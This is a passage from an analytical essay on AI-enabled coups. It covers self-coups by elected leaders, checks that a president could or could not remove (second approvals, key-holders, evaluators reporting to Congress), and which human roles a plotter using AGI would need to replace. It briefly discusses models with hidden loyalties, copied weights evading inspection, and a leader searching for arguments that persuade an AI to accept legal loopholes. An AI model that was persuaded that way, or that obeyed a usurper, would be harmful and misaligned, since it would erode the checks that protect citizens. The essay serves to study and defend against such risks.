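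### When the lawful leader is the danger

Military coups ended more than 61 percent of the democracies that collapsed between 1789 and 2008, according to Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization*. The article also names elected leaders who carried out self-coups, using the army to close parliament or repress opponents: Louis-Napoleon in France in 1851, Alberto Fujimori in Peru in 1992 and Kais Saied in Tunisia in 2021. Davidson thinks established democracies are well protected against military coups but less so against self-coups. His main example is Venezuela, where the leader spent many years removing checks on his power.

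Norms of obedience can help such a leader. An officer who accepts that civilians have the right to be wrong will normally obey unless an order is plainly unlawful, and a careful president may never give an order like that. He could replace some officials, declare an emergency on thin evidence, and then send troops to "protect" the legislature, with a lawyer's opinion supporting each step. If human soldiers refuse, he loses cooperation he needs, but Davidson says current law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the commander in chief.

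Many of the controls that governments developed for nuclear weapons and armies would be valuable against a disloyal general but would strengthen a president in a self-coup. A coded lock would stop a general from using the AGI system, but not a president who holds the codes. Monitoring that reports only to the White House would show him which staff are resisting, and his power to dismiss commanders would let him remove them. A second laboratory that also reports to him would give him two systems instead of one.

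A control binds the president only if he cannot remove it on his own. Congress can refuse funding, require a second approval before anyone changes whom a model obeys, and let evaluators report directly to its committees. Courts can order a halt. Key-holders with fixed terms can refuse to turn their keys, if judges uphold those terms. But someone still has to carry out these decisions. If a court ordered the project to stop and the president ordered it to continue, the outcome might depend on which order the data center's staff obeyed.

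Forethought recommends buying military AI from several providers and ensuring that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. It would give the legislature, auditors and other independent bodies the same level of access to powerful AI as the head of state. Forethought also wants AI systems to follow the law, but recognizes that this is hard to specify. A system trained on the letter of the law might accept a loophole that a human officer would reject as absurd, and a president with exclusive access to better AI could search for arguments that persuade the system. If every military system instead obeyed a committee's reading of the rules, the committee could take over. A supreme court can't do that today because soldiers would ignore a ruling that put the judges in charge of the country.

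The paper concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that he could not remove all of them alone, and that leaders who do not yet know who will hold the best system have good reason to limit everyone. The case for passing Torges's two-party checks early is similar.

### The people AI would still need

Automation has often created more work for people than its supporters expected. Drones carry no pilot, but keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours still took about 168 people, and the larger Global Hawk took 300. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 per mission. These are old Air Force figures quoted in a comment on the forum GreaterWrong, and the comparison is rough because a fighter's mission may last only a few hours.

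*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on military automation, explains that a new technology replaces some jobs but makes others more valuable. Cars replaced carriages, but they needed roads, repair shops and gasoline stations. Computers created large industries that design, connect and repair them. An AGI project would need chips, electricity, cooling and network cables, and people outside the project supply most of these. A government that used AGI to rule would also need to collect taxes, pay wages and keep the water running.

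The article also describes how military software fails. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising President Reagan's missile defense program. He argued that nobody could write such a large program and have it work the first time, against unknown enemy weapons, without realistic testing. Military software became reliable only because people repaired it in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile defense battle would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for repairs.

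Predictions of a military revolution also have a poor record. The article includes the joke that war "at machine speed" is always ten years away. In the 1980s, people in arms control worried that automated defenses would take decisions about escalation away from humans, and Huntington had earlier been too pessimistic about the Cold War. In 2016, Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* warned that rulers with autonomous weapons would no longer need to reward supporters for their loyalty. The post acknowledged that rulers still need large bureaucracies, whose members expect something in return, but did not treat this as a decisive objection.

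In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College predicts that AGI will control the decisive early battles and that any military that keeps humans in the loop will lose. But he thinks armies will still need soldiers to hold ground and staff officers to write the commander's instructions to the AI, perhaps tens of thousands of pages long. If he is right, civilian leaders would have to review those instructions in peacetime, because they would have no chance to change them during the fighting.

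AI could also strengthen institutions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that this depends on whether AI mainly assists human oversight or replaces it. A small congressional staff with good AI tools could check more records than a large staff can now.

This is a strong case against expecting a ruler to govern alone with machines in the next few years. Parnas's argument should also worry a plotter, who can't rehearse a coup under realistic conditions and gets only one attempt. But the difficulties of war apply less to a coup at home. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that AI does well where institutions are stable and data are plentiful, and badly in the chaos of war. A president seizing power would work in his own capital, with accurate maps, familiar networks and government records.

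Past failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they used to be. Lacey reports that the Maven targeting system made targeting five times faster, and that adding Claude made it another ten times faster. This replaced a great deal of staff work, though choosing targets is a very different task from holding a city.

### Which jobs would have to go first

Whether a plotter could do without people depends on whose refusal would stop him, and how soon. Soldiers and police near the seat of government could stop him within hours. So could officers who pass on orders, people who run communications networks, and technicians who can cut a data center's power. A refusal by mechanics, supply clerks or payroll staff would take weeks to have much effect. If chip factories stopped work, a government with enough chips might not be affected for a year.

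A plotter would have to replace the first group, or get its members to stand aside, before he acted. He could leave nearly everyone else in their jobs. Singh's logic suggests that most of them would keep working once they believed that the new government controlled the armed forces. These slower groups still affect how long a usurper lasts. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through society, and he thinks advanced AI could replace the people whose cooperation that government lacked.

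Armies may be automating in a dangerous order. Combat jobs, where refusal works fastest, could disappear early, while the support jobs cited in the case against automation would last longest. Palladium's *War by Other Means* expects machines to take over combat while people move back into maintenance, refinement and training. Russia and Ukraine have both fielded fully autonomous drones that have killed people. In an American test that Lacey cites, one person could control 110 drones 97 percent of the time.

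Robots that could hold a building or police a street would require significant technical progress, as Forethought acknowledges, so a plotter would probably still need some human troops. But he might need only as many as the plotters in Dahomey did if AI disabled communications and persuaded the rest of the army that resistance was hopeless. The danger could therefore come well before armies are fully automated.

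The other exception is the technicians who maintain data centers and the power grid. Their work is physical and varied, so it may be hard to automate, and they can stop a system in minutes if it has no copies running elsewhere. A government that wanted to preserve the old check could keep people in these posts by law, teach them who may lawfully give them orders, and protect them from dismissal for obeying a court. Doing so would make it slower to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that competition will push armies to replace human operators, and suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep humans in control. If rivals accepted such limits, keeping people in these posts would carry less military risk.

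| Assumption | How far it holds for an AGI project | Which part of the theory survives |
|---|---|---|
| Force needs many cooperating people | It holds while soldiers, police and data-center staff are human, and may fail first for drones and cyberattacks | Singh's account of how people choose sides, and norms for the staff who can stop the system quickly |
| Units are visible | It holds for large data centers but not for copied weights or hidden loyalties | Feaver's monitoring, if inspectors can see the logs and the use of computing power |
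| Expertise builds slowly | It holds for overseers but not for the models | Huntington's and Janowitz's norms for the human staff, as long as the models still need them |
| Military and civilian spheres are separate | It barely holds, because one model can serve both | Kohn's standard that civilians make or approve every decision, but not Huntington's division of labor |
| The danger comes from officers | It holds in part, because presidents, directors and engineers are also dangerous | Feaver's model of delegation, if Congress and the courts can check the president as well as the commander |
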